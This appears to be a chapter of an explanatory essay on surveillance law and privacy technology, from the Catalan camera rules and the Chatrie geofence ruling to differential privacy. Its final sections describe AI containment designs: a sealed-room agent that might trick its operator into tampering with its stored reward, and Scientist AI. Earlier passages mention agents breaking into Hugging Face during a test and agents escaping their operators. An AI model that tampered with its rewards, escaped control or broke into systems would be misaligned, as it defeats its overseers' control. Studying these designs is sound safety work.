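Catalonia's data-protection authority has turned these principles into detailed instructions for cameras, including those on drones, vehicles and clothing. The instructions took effect on 8 November 2026. They apply mainly to public bodies, and to private ones whose cameras relate to public services, according to the law firm Sheppard's summary, *Catalan DPA Adopts Video Surveillance Circular* (2026).

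If a Catalan council wants a camera over the bicycle racks at a bus station after several thefts, it must explain in an internal report, before switching the camera on, why it needs it and whether something less intrusive would do, such as stronger racks or an attendant. If it planned systematic monitoring on a large scale, it would have to write a fuller data-protection impact assessment instead. Before the camera films anyone, even during testing, the council must also put up a notice telling people who is responsible for the pictures and what rights they have.

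The council must delete footage when it no longer needs it, generally within a month. If someone steals a bicycle on the 20th, the council can keep the clip of the theft as evidence but must still delete the rest. It could not avoid this rule by having software write a description of the scene every minute, because the GDPR also covers text from which someone could identify a cyclist.

The necessity test is the easiest part to evade because the council writes the report itself and probably wants the camera. An outsider can see whether the notice is there, and an inspector can check whether old footage is still on the disk.

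If the council hired an AI company to analyse the pictures, the GDPR would allow the company to use them only on the council's instructions. The company could not keep a copy to train its own models unless it had its own legal basis.

### What American states and towns allow

The United States has no general law limiting the collection and use of personal data. At a hearing in June 2026, Congressman Gus Bilirakis said that whether Americans' data is protected "depends entirely on which state they're in" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*). Illinois, for instance, requires companies to get people's consent before recording the geometry of their faces, and lets people sue companies that don't. Clearview settled one such case in 2022 by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private companies anywhere in the country.

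The hearing concerned the SECURE Data Act, a bill that would create a single national standard. According to Mondaq's *The SECURE Data Act*, it would cover companies that process the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and have revenue of at least $25 million, which would include the large AI developers. But the bill might override the Illinois law, and people could no longer sue for themselves. Officials would have to give a company at least 45 days to correct a violation before acting against it. A company would count as a data broker only if it got half its revenue from data, so a large company with other businesses could sell a great deal of data without counting as one.

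US states differ on how long police may keep records from licence-plate readers. New Hampshire requires police to delete most records within three minutes, while Georgia lets them keep records for up to 30 months. A three-minute limit still lets police receive an alert about a stolen car, but prevents them from looking up where everyone else drove last week.

Towns can also refuse the cameras. Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), one issue of a newsletter that summarises press reports, lists several such decisions from around the first week of November:

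- Voters in League City, Texas, rejected Flock's plate readers, and the city is to disable them.
- Edgewood, Kentucky, voted unanimously to remove its four Flock devices.
- Haverhill, Massachusetts, cancelled its police contract with Flock, and New Bedford, in the same state, decided not to renew its own.
- Milford, Connecticut, chose restriction over removal, and its Board of Alders unanimously voted to require approval for any expansion of surveillance.

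Police forces argue that plate readers help them find stolen cars, missing people and suspects they would otherwise miss, and that a number plate on a public road is hardly private. After a gunman killed two students at Brown University in December 2025, for example, police used Flock's cameras to help trace a car that a witness had described. There is less evidence that the readers prevent crime. Cynthia Lum and colleagues ran a randomised trial with two Virginia police forces and reported in 2011 that patrols with plate readers did not reduce crime in the places they targeted. The police case is therefore strongest for alerts and for searches soon after a crime, neither of which requires months of records about everyone.

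Officers can also misuse the readers. Crow's Nest lists a former Florida deputy who faces charges of running more than 100 searches on his wife, and another who was charged over 381 searches before prosecutors dropped the case.

A town's vote to end its contract with Flock does not necessarily stop the recording. In Excelsior Springs, Missouri, police disclosed that Flock cameras covered with bags were still capturing data about drivers. After a town ends its contract, Flock can still sell cameras to shops and homeowners' associations there, so the vote restricts the police more than the company.

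### Three steps from a robbery to a name

In the United States, the main limit on the state's access to such data is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant from a magistrate to search for evidence. To get one, they must show *probable cause*, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence, and describe exactly what they will search.

For decades the Fourth Amendment gave little protection to records held by companies. Under the *third-party doctrine*, someone who hands information to a company accepts the risk that the company will pass it to the police. The Supreme Court developed this doctrine in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone-mast records without a warrant, and the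 Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

The Supreme Court settled that question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He had appeared to be talking on a phone, according to witnesses and camera footage. The police had no suspect, so they got a three-step *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to say which phones were inside a chosen area at a chosen time. At the time, Google stored the movements of more than 500 million people who had switched on its Location History service.

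1. Google listed, without names, the phones within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. It found 19.
2. The police chose nine of these, and Google showed where they had gone over two hours, both inside and outside the circle.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google gave them the users' names, email addresses and phone numbers.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020 alone.

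Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the Court's opinion, and four of the others joined it. Kagan reasoned that Location History was more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*, because it logged a phone about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could place it within 20 metres. She rejected the government's argument that two hours of data were too little to count as a search. Even one visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private, she wrote, and a two-hour limit barely restricts police who can choose any two hours from a complete record. She also rejected the argument that users had volunteered the data by switching the service on, since almost everything people do on a smartphone involves switching something on.

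Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would drop the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test because he thinks judges have no way to apply it. He asked instead whether the data belonged to Chatrie. Google's terms called it the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, so Gorsuch counted it among the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects, even though Google held it. This approach might protect people less where an app's terms don't give them such control.

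Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a customer's trips for its own business. He considered two hours of location data from around a public place far less intrusive than the records in *Carpenter*, and noted that most Google users do without Location History. He also asked why phone locations need a warrant when bank records, which can show payments to the same psychiatrist or clinic, do not. The majority answered only in part, calling location data uniquely revealing, but a year of card payments may reveal more than two hours of movements.

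### What a warrant for everyone nearby must show

The Supreme Court left the Court of Appeals to decide whether this warrant was valid, including whether the police had shown probable cause and described the search precisely enough at each step. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because the police chose whom to examine more closely without going back to the magistrate. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine phones they chose had travelled to or from places that included homes, a school and a hospital.

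Chatrie also challenged the first step, arguing that to find 19 phones, Google had to search the records of all its Location History users, which is like opening every safe-deposit box in a bank because one may contain stolen goods. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that this argument would also threaten orders for every phone that used a particular mast, and for everyone who searched the web for a certain poison, if courts accepted it. A federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi has already held that geofence warrants are unconstitutional. Chatrie himself may gain nothing, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a faulty warrant.

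Google can no longer answer such warrants from Location History, which it now keeps on users' phones, but the ruling still matters for other companies that store locations. It applies less clearly to licence-plate readers. Kagan said an older case about following a car was different partly because that car had stayed on public roads, and plate readers record only in public places like these. Courts may have to decide how many readers a town can install before their records become as revealing as a phone's location records.

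The Fourth Amendment binds the government and anyone who searches on its behalf. If police told an AI company to search customers' records with its software, that could count as a police search, but the Amendment would not apply if the company did so for its own reasons. The ruling offers some protection to people whose data an AI company holds. Kagan compared Location History to emails, photographs and calendars that users reasonably regard as their own, so police would probably need a warrant to read someone's emails through a connected AI assistant. The Court has not said whether conversations with the assistant get the same protection.

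### Messages collected for foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives intelligence agencies a separate power to require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The collection therefore includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and agencies can later search it for a particular American.

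Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the law lets each approval remain in force for its full term. The current approval ends on 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

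The House voted 235 to 191 in April to renew Section 702 until 2029, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports. The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law, and some members wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. More than two dozen groups objected in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. They argued that reform had become more urgent because AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data. Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November.

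The FBI's director, Kash Patel, says that more than 99 per cent of its searches comply with the rules. That figure would mean little if some searches were never logged, because auditors could not check them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of an unpublished court ruling that criticised the government for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging these as searches.

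The proposed warrant rules would protect only Americans, so a German who uses an American email service would remain a possible target. An AI company that stores its users' conversations and files could well count as a provider under Section 702. The law would then compel the company to hand over data without limiting how much it collects.

### Buying what the police would need a warrant to demand

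*Chatrie* concerned records that police had ordered a company to produce. Just Security concludes that the ruling gives no guidance on whether the government may buy similar records from brokers, as any private customer can. The opinion's wording could support either answer. Kagan wrote at one point that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location data, which would exclude purchases. But her final statement of the rule refers to the government's "access" to the data, which a buyer also gets. She added that people do not give up their privacy to the government merely by using their phones in ordinary ways. A court that gave weight to this point might doubt that the government can avoid needing a warrant by paying for the data.

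Government agencies are still buying access to personal data. The Department of Homeland Security plans to pay Thomson Reuters $125 million for access to its databases, according to Common Dreams' *Thomson Reuters Slammed for Deal That Gives ICE Access to Private Profiles*. These include CLEAR, which combines addresses, phone records, vehicle registrations, licence-plate records and social-media activity. A procurement document describes continuous monitoring of "millions of individuals and entities of interest". Thomson Reuters says that CLEAR contains nothing for which police traditionally need a warrant. Even if that is true of each record separately, combining them raises the concern behind *Carpenter*, that a complete account of someone's movements reveals more than any one sighting.

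The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain records that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The House passed an earlier version by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In March 2026, supporters included the act in a larger bill that would also extend Section 702 for four years with new restrictions. BillTrack50's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026) lists that bill as in committee, and it was still there in mid-May. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

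Two other bills would add warrant requirements. Congressman Keith Self (2026) introduced one in July that would require federal agencies to get a warrant before searching data from state and local systems, including plate readers. It would apply to the kind of access the Border Patrol has had to towns' Flock records. A broader bill, reproduced in The Lobby News' *Surveillance Accountability Act* (2026), would require a warrant for any search that significantly intrudes on someone's privacy and let people sue over violations. It was with the House Judiciary Committee when the page appeared.

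States can restrict their own agencies' data purchases without Congress, but they cannot stop a federal agency from buying data. Montana passed such a restriction in 2025. Wisconsin legislators proposed a similar law that year, and ACLU of Wisconsin's *4th Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* (2025) supports the proposal.

The federal purchase bill restricts only government agencies, so an AI company could still buy Nora's location history and have a model analyse it. An AI agent with a budget could do the same if a broker was willing to sell to whoever had set up the agent.

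### Faces in a crowd

The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build or enlarge face-recognition databases by *untargeted scraping*, which means collecting pictures of faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies to companies as well as police, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is aimed at databases like Clearview's and does not cover an AI that collects people's writing, movements or purchases.

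A second ban applies only to law enforcement. Police may not use *real-time remote biometric identification* in public places, which in practice usually means comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as they walk past a camera. The Act allows exceptions where this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
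- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the country must have passed its own law permitting such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results. Crow's Nest reports that in Hong Kong, by contrast, a police inspector can approve a face search, so the police supervise themselves.

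The EU AI Act restricts face recognition in recorded footage less than live face recognition. It classes systems that search recorded footage as high-risk and generally requires police to seek approval for searches aimed at a particular suspect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to stand-alone systems, which include most police face recognition. Until then, officers who compare faces an hour after filming are subject to fewer AI-specific rules than officers who compare them immediately, though data-protection law applies to both. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

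The United Kingdom kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but did not adopt the AI Act, so these bans do not apply there. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, because its policies left officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The court did not forbid the technology, and police forces responded by writing more precise policies. Crow's Nest lists a deployment by Kent Police in Chatham and one planned by Avon and Somerset Police in Bath. British police can put people wanted for fairly minor offences on their watchlists, which the AI Act would not allow for live searches in the EU.

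### When software breaks the rules

All these laws bind people and organisations, and an AI agent is neither. Under the GDPR, responsibility falls on the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If a company sends an agent to compare hotel prices and the agent, unprompted, starts compiling files on the guests, no person or organisation has chosen that purpose. A regulator would probably hold the company responsible for deploying the agent without adequate controls, but the company might blame the developer, who might blame the company's instructions.

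Criminal law has a similar difficulty, because America's main computer-crime statute generally requires that a person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. To bring charges under it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, prosecutors would have had to show that a person intended the break-in. A victim could instead sue for negligence, which requires showing only that the company failed to take reasonable care.

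The threat of fines and lawsuits gives companies a reason to control their agents, but it would not deter an agent that had escaped its operator and did not care what happened to the company. Limits on collection would still limit what such an agent could find. If it broke into the Catalan council's system, it would find only about a month of footage of the bicycle racks, because the council would already have deleted the rest.

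## Can data be useful without exposing the people in it?

The Catalan council's old footage is safe from an intruder only if the council really deletes it. Engineers can sometimes build a system so that the data never exists, or so that the system's operators cannot read it. They can add such safeguards at every stage, from when a sensor records something to when someone publishes a result.

### Sending less in the first place

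Detailed readings from a smart electricity meter can show which television channel a household is watching, according to *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). Yet the electricity company needs only the results of particular calculations, such as the bill. Even when electricity costs more in the evening, a meter that stores the prices can calculate the bill and send one figure a month instead of 2,880 quarter-hourly readings.

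The company then has no readings to lose, sell or hand to the police. But it also has none for tracing faults or planning new cables, so it may resist a design that goes further than the legal duty of data minimisation.

### Google's location histories

Geofence warrants like the one in *Chatrie* relied on Sensorvault, a single Google database of location histories. Google (2026) told the Supreme Court that since 2022 it had objected to more than 3,000 such warrants on constitutional grounds, including one that covered over 1,000 people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. The police never replied to more than 2,500 of these objections.

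In December 2023 Google announced a different design. According to EFF, phones would store the history by default and delete it after three months unless the user chose otherwise, and Google would encrypt any backup so that even Google could not read it. Google says that by July 2025 it had deleted every history on its servers or moved it to users' phones.

The police can still get a warrant for a known suspect's phone. But they used geofence warrants when they knew the place and not the person, and *Google, Sensorvault, and the Supreme Court* points out that there is no longer a single database to search. The redesign therefore ended a practice that Google had been fighting one warrant at a time.

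It removed only one database. EFF notes that Google collects other location data, and The Record reports that other technology companies have not changed their practices. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants, according to a judge cited by the Supreme Court, though Google is the only company known to have answered them. Users also lose some convenience. Google warns them that edits they make on one device will not appear on another.

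Keeping data on a phone protects it only from observers who cannot get into the phone. If Nora lets an AI assistant read the location history on her phone, the company that makes the assistant may learn where she has been from the questions and answers the assistant sends back.

### Deleting early

Google's default retention period had been 18 months, so the cut to three months would reduce what a thief could take in a single breach by five-sixths. It would help less against an intruder who secretly kept copying the database, because deleting Google's records would not delete the intruder's copies. After a year, the intruder would have 15 months of records instead of 30.

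Once people share information, they can seldom control what the recipient does with it, a difficulty Trask and colleagues call the *copy problem*. An observer with continuous access, such as an AI already running inside the system, would lose very little under a deletion rule if it could write its own notes before the data is deleted.

### Computing on data nobody can read

Some calculations need data from many people. *Secure multi-party computation* lets several computers work out a result together without any of them seeing the data. Suppose three households want to know how much electricity they use in total, but none wants to reveal its own figure. Each splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it if the hundreds are ignored, and sends one to each of three computers. For example, a household could split 12 into 45, 81 and 86, which add up to 212.

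| Household's use | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 45 | 81 | 86 |
| 7 units | 30 | 14 | 63 |
| 20 units | 92 | 58 | 70 |
| Column total | 67 | 53 | 19 |

The three column totals add up to 39, the right answer. Computer A received only 45, 30 and 92, which reveal nothing about any household. Combining the numbers from two computers would reveal nothing beyond the total, but combining those from all three would reveal everything, so the method depends on choosing operators who are unlikely to conspire. For smart meters, Trask and colleagues suggest sharing control with groups such as consumer organisations.

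*Homomorphic encryption* needs only one computer. The customer encrypts the data, the company calculates with the encrypted numbers, and only the customer can decrypt the answer. Trask and colleagues say it takes a lot of computation even for fairly simple tasks, whereas multi-party computation needs less computation but many more messages. Apple now uses homomorphic encryption to recognise landmarks in people's photographs. The iPhone turns part of a picture into a list of numbers and encrypts it, and Apple's server looks for a match without being able to read the list. Some users objected when they discovered the feature around the end of 2024, because Apple had switched it on without asking them.

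A method that needs less computation is a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a processor that decrypts and processes data while keeping it hidden from the rest of the machine. Enclaves are fast enough for large AI models. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, but which requires physical access to the server. Enclaves may therefore protect data better against a remote intruder than against the company that houses the server.

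### Training without pooling the data

*Federated learning* lets a company train an AI model on data that stays on people's devices. Google has used it to improve the word suggestions on its phone keyboard.

1. A server sends the current model to many phones.
2. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own data and works out how the model's numbers should change.
3. The phones send back these changes, called updates, and the server averages them into a better model.

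The updates can reveal the data. Suppose a very simple model predicts how tired Nora will say she is by multiplying her heart rate and hours of sleep by one weight each, then adding the two results and a constant. The usual training method calculates a *gradient* for each weight and for the constant, which determines how to adjust that number. The constant's gradient is the model's error, and each weight's gradient is the error times the corresponding input. If the error is 0.5, her heart rate is 72 and she slept six hours, the phone sends gradients of 36, 3 and 0.5. The server can divide the first two by the third to recover 72 and 6.

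A phone that averages over many nights mixes these products together, which makes them harder to separate. *SPEAR++* (2025) uses dictionary learning, an established mathematical technique, to separate larger batches than an earlier attack could. The attacker is an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the rules and only analyses what it receives.

Researchers are still publishing such attacks. *No More Guessing* (2026) presents one whose results the attacker can verify, and *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) presents one against image models that devices adapt by training only a small set of extra numbers. It is less clear how much danger these attacks pose in practice. *SPEAR++* says that researchers poorly understand when the threat is realistic, and *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a gap between controlled demonstrations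 and real deployments. Hospitals may therefore expose patients by trusting federated learning too much, or lose useful research by abandoning it out of fear.

Phones can also split their updates as the three households split their figures, so that the server sees only the total. But comparing totals can still reveal one person's update. If the server adds up the updates from 1,000 phones on Monday and from all of them except Nora's on Tuesday, and the other 999 updates haven't changed, it can find hers by subtracting Tuesday's total from Monday's.

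### Limiting what results reveal

*Differential privacy* sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. A procedure *M* satisfies it if

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*y*) ∈ *S*]

for every two datasets *x* and *y* that differ in only one person's data, and for every set *S* of possible results. Pr is probability, which comes from random noise that the procedure adds, and ∈ means "is in". The number *e* is about 2.718. The Greek letter *ε* (epsilon) is the limit on privacy loss, and a smaller *ε* means stronger protection. If *ε* is 0, one person's data makes no difference at all, and the results are useless because nobody's data can affect them. Many systems use a looser version that adds a very small number, *δ* (delta), to the right-hand side.

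The simplest example is *randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions. In one version, each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Each person therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4.

Someone who has done the embarrassing thing says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so *e*^*ε* = 3 and *ε* = ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Nora had done it should raise that to 25 per cent after hearing her say "yes".

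The survey can still estimate the share *p* of people who have done it, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2. If 3,000 of 10,000 people say "yes", the best estimate of *p* is 10 per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. That margin is three times what truthful answers would give, so the survey needs about nine times as many people for the same accuracy.

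A trusted organisation that held the true answers could produce a much more accurate count by adding noise only to the total. With the same *ε*, its count would typically be off by about one person, compared with almost 90 for randomised response. But the organisation would then hold everyone's true answers, which processing on the device avoids.

Differential privacy, unlike removing names, does not depend on guessing what else an observer knows. Its limit on privacy loss holds even if the observer has every other database in the world and a far better AI than exists today, because no later analysis of the published result can increase that loss. This makes it the best available defence against the re-identification attacks that AI has made easy.

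It does not hide facts about people in general. If a survey shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise the premium of a smoker who never took part. A knowledge-maximising AI trying to understand humanity could learn a lot from such results, though it would learn little about Nora that was not true of people like her.

### Ten answers about the same fact

Suppose Nora's phone answers the same question ten times, with fresh coin flips each time. The limits on privacy loss add up, so *ε* rises from 1.1 to about 11. In the worst case, all ten answers are "yes", which is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as likely if the fact is true as if it is false. An observer who believes the majority, and guesses after a tie, will be right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent after one answer.

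This gradually weakens the protection in any system that keeps sensing. A meter that used randomised response to report every 15 minutes whether anyone was home would reach a total *ε* of about 105 in a day. To keep the day's total at 1.1, it would have to give the true answer only 50.3 per cent of the time. An estimate of how many homes were occupied at a given moment would then need about 90 million households to be as accurate as the survey of 10,000.

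Two methods can partly limit the privacy loss from repeated answers. A phone can save its randomised answer and repeat it, which adds no further loss as long as the fact stays the same. When there are many small losses, more careful accounting gives a bound on the total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, provided a small *δ* is acceptable. Neither method allows unlimited answers about facts that change every day while keeping the total loss small.

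Protection also depends on what counts as one person's data. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model that it trained with an *ε* of at most 2. The limit applies to each stretch of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), so a secret that appears in many documents gets less protection than one that appears in a single document.

Large companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, but buyers may struggle to judge a vendor's promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in its data. NIST, the American standards agency, says a lack of standards has made the technology harder to use well. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) describes "privacy hazards" that arise when engineers implement the mathematics. For example, the way a computer rounds numbers can break the privacy guarantee.

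### A camera that reports only weapons

Differential privacy would be useless for a weapon alarm, because the alarm has to depend on one person. With an *ε* of 1.1, a camera that missed a gunman only 5 per cent of the time could stay silent in at most 15 per cent of cases without one, so it would raise a false alarm in at least 85 per cent of them.

A broader approach is *structured transparency*, which Trask and colleagues define as enforcing rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is inside. With security footage, by contrast, the police usually have to look at everyone else in the picture to find out whether a suspect was in a station. Trask and colleagues call this the *bundling problem*.

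Structured transparency has five parts, which its proponents illustrate with a letter. A station camera that reports only weapons and keeps no footage could use all five.

| Part | In a letter | In the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy: those who process the data cannot see it | The envelope | A chip inside the camera analyses each picture and erases it within a second |
| Output privacy: the result reveals nothing extra | Leaving private matters out | The camera sends only "weapon", with the time and place |
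| Input verification: the data is genuine | The signature | The chip checks that pictures come from its own lens |
| Output verification: the processing was correct | The wax seal | The camera proves which version of the software it is running |
| Flow governance: nobody can change the rules alone | A safe with a combination lock | New software needs approval from several organisations |

Suppose 20,000 passengers pass the camera each day, two of them armed, and it wrongly flags one unarmed passenger in 1,000. It will send about 22 alarms a day, 20 of them false. On average, the alarms reveal about a hundredth of a bit per passenger, while identifying someone takes 33 bits. A knowledge-maximising AI that received only the alarms would learn almost nothing about the passengers.

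### Who checks the software?

Passengers on the platform cannot tell whether the camera really erases its pictures. A public authority could give an inspector access to the footage, but the inspector could misuse it, so somebody would have to watch the inspector too. Trask and colleagues call this the *recursive oversight problem*. They propose letting auditors run specific tests on data they cannot otherwise see, with mathematical proof that the tests ran correctly. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) adds that even small organisations could audit information this way.

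Auditors could test the camera by walking past it with dummy weapons, recording everything it transmits and comparing its software with the approved version. They would also have to open some cameras and look for hidden storage. These checks would catch many faults, but a forged proof from a broken enclave might still fool the auditors.

Outsiders can sometimes test a promise without special access. In 2022 Google said it would delete records of visits to places such as abortion clinics. Accountable Tech, a campaign group, ran experiments and found that in about half of them Google had kept location data revealing such visits, according to EPIC, an American privacy organisation. The two groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission in January 2024. The later move to phones is harder for outsiders to test because they cannot look inside Google's servers. When the Supreme Court described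 the move, it cited only Google's brief.

### When the owner wants more

The station's owner would soon have a good reason to ask for pictures. With 20 false alarms a day, staff need to see who set off an alarm before they send armed police. In October 2025 an AI system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, apparently mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun. People who reviewed the picture cancelled the alert, which they could not have done if the camera had sent no picture, but police still came and handcuffed the student.

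As a compromise, the owner could let the camera send one picture of each flagged passenger to a trained reviewer and erase it a minute later unless the reviewer sees a weapon. That would expose 22 people a day instead of 20,000. After a stabbing, the police might ask for an hour of footage before each alarm, and later they might ask to search for a missing child. Each request might be reasonable, but together they would turn the detector back into an ordinary security camera.

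Software makes such changes easy, since one update could have every camera in the city look for faces instead of guns. An AI that can install updates could make the change too. Suppose three organisations must all approve any new version, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful one. If they decide independently, the chance that a harmful version passes is one in 1,000. But in the week after an attack, all three would be under the same pressure, so their decisions would probably not be independent.

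Good safeguards also don't ensure that data is used for a good purpose. Trask and colleagues concede that a company could analyse people's online activity while it stays perfectly encrypted and still use what it learns to manipulate them, and say one must always ask "ideal for whom?" A camera in Xinjiang that reported only whether a passer-by looked Uyghur, and kept no footage, could have all five parts of structured transparency.

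The most durable limits are physical. If the station used a sensor too coarse to show a face, no software update could make it recognise one, and the owner would have to buy and install new cameras.

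## Can an AI system be limited in what it seeks or is used to find?

A sensor that records little detail limits what any observer can learn, but hospitals, police forces and phone owners often need detailed records, and an AI system may be able to access them. Its designers can try to limit what the system itself looks for. Its supplier can set terms that limit what customers use it to find, though a powerful customer may refuse those terms, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

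### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an agent that would gain nothing from power over the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. It works in episodes and chooses actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only. No information leaves the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and its remaining steps earn no reward.

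Suppose the agent could spend ten minutes persuading the operator to connect it to a thousand cameras tomorrow. An agent maximising its total reward over many years might do so. The boxed agent would lose ten minutes of reward and gain nothing, because tomorrow falls in another episode. Facts about the outside world are useful to it only if they help it earn reward before the door opens.

The agent still has to learn, and for this the design borrows from knowledge-seeking agents. At the start of each episode it explores with probability

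*p* = min(1, *η* × *IG*)

where *IG* is the information it expects to gain by exploring and *η* (the Greek letter eta) is a constant that the designers choose. In an exploratory episode a human mentor picks the actions. The agent's uncertainty therefore determines how often it explores, but a person decides how. Exploration becomes rarer as the agent learns.

A loophole remains because the computer stores each reward in its memory. The agent might suspect that the stored number is what counts, and that it could trick the operator into having someone change that number after the operator leaves the room. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits this hypothesis as well as it fits the hypothesis that the reward originally given is what counts.

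Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory. For each extra unit of memory that a hypothesis needs during an episode, the agent multiplies its starting weight by *β* (beta), a number between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, a hypothesis that needs 20 extra units starts with about a millionth of the weight. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so the agent should come to favour hypotheses in which outside events make no difference to its current rewards. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as *β* approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with such hypotheses approaches 1. The proof relies on several assumptions:

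- The room really is sealed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The truth is among the agent's hypotheses. To make sure of this, the agent has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds, which no real computer could do.
- Every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that ties rewards to outside events needs more memory than the true one. The only evidence offered is that, among successful programs on a set of standard test tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

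Even then, the theorem covers only what happens eventually. For the period before that, there is just an informal argument that the agent would learn early on that an open door means no more reward.

The room also makes the agent much less useful. The agent cannot look anything up, so a doctor who wanted its advice would have to type in the patient's records. It has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, even if they contain errors the operator cannot detect. The room also does not restrict what the operator brings in, so a police officer could type in Nora's phone records and ask which clinic she visits.

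### An AI that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, proposes building AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called Scientist AI, which has two parts. A *world model* produces theories that could explain the data it has been given, and assigns each a probability. An *inference machine* uses those theories to calculate the probability of a given answer to a question. It treats each question separately, with no aim that carries over to the next.

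The Scientist AI's designers argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their system would have intelligence, no goals and little means to act, because it produces only probabilities. Each question has only one correct probability given the theories, so a perfectly trained system could not choose its answers to steer events. A real system would only come close to this. Forecasts can also change what they predict, as when a published election forecast affects turnout, so the designers suggest asking the Scientist AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist.

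One objection is that a scientist needs data, and asking for data is an action. Suppose a health agency asks the Scientist AI which of ten databases would reveal most about how an outbreak spread. The AI only ranks them. But if a program automatically requests the top database, gives its records to the AI and asks again, the program and the AI together behave much like a knowledge-seeking agent.

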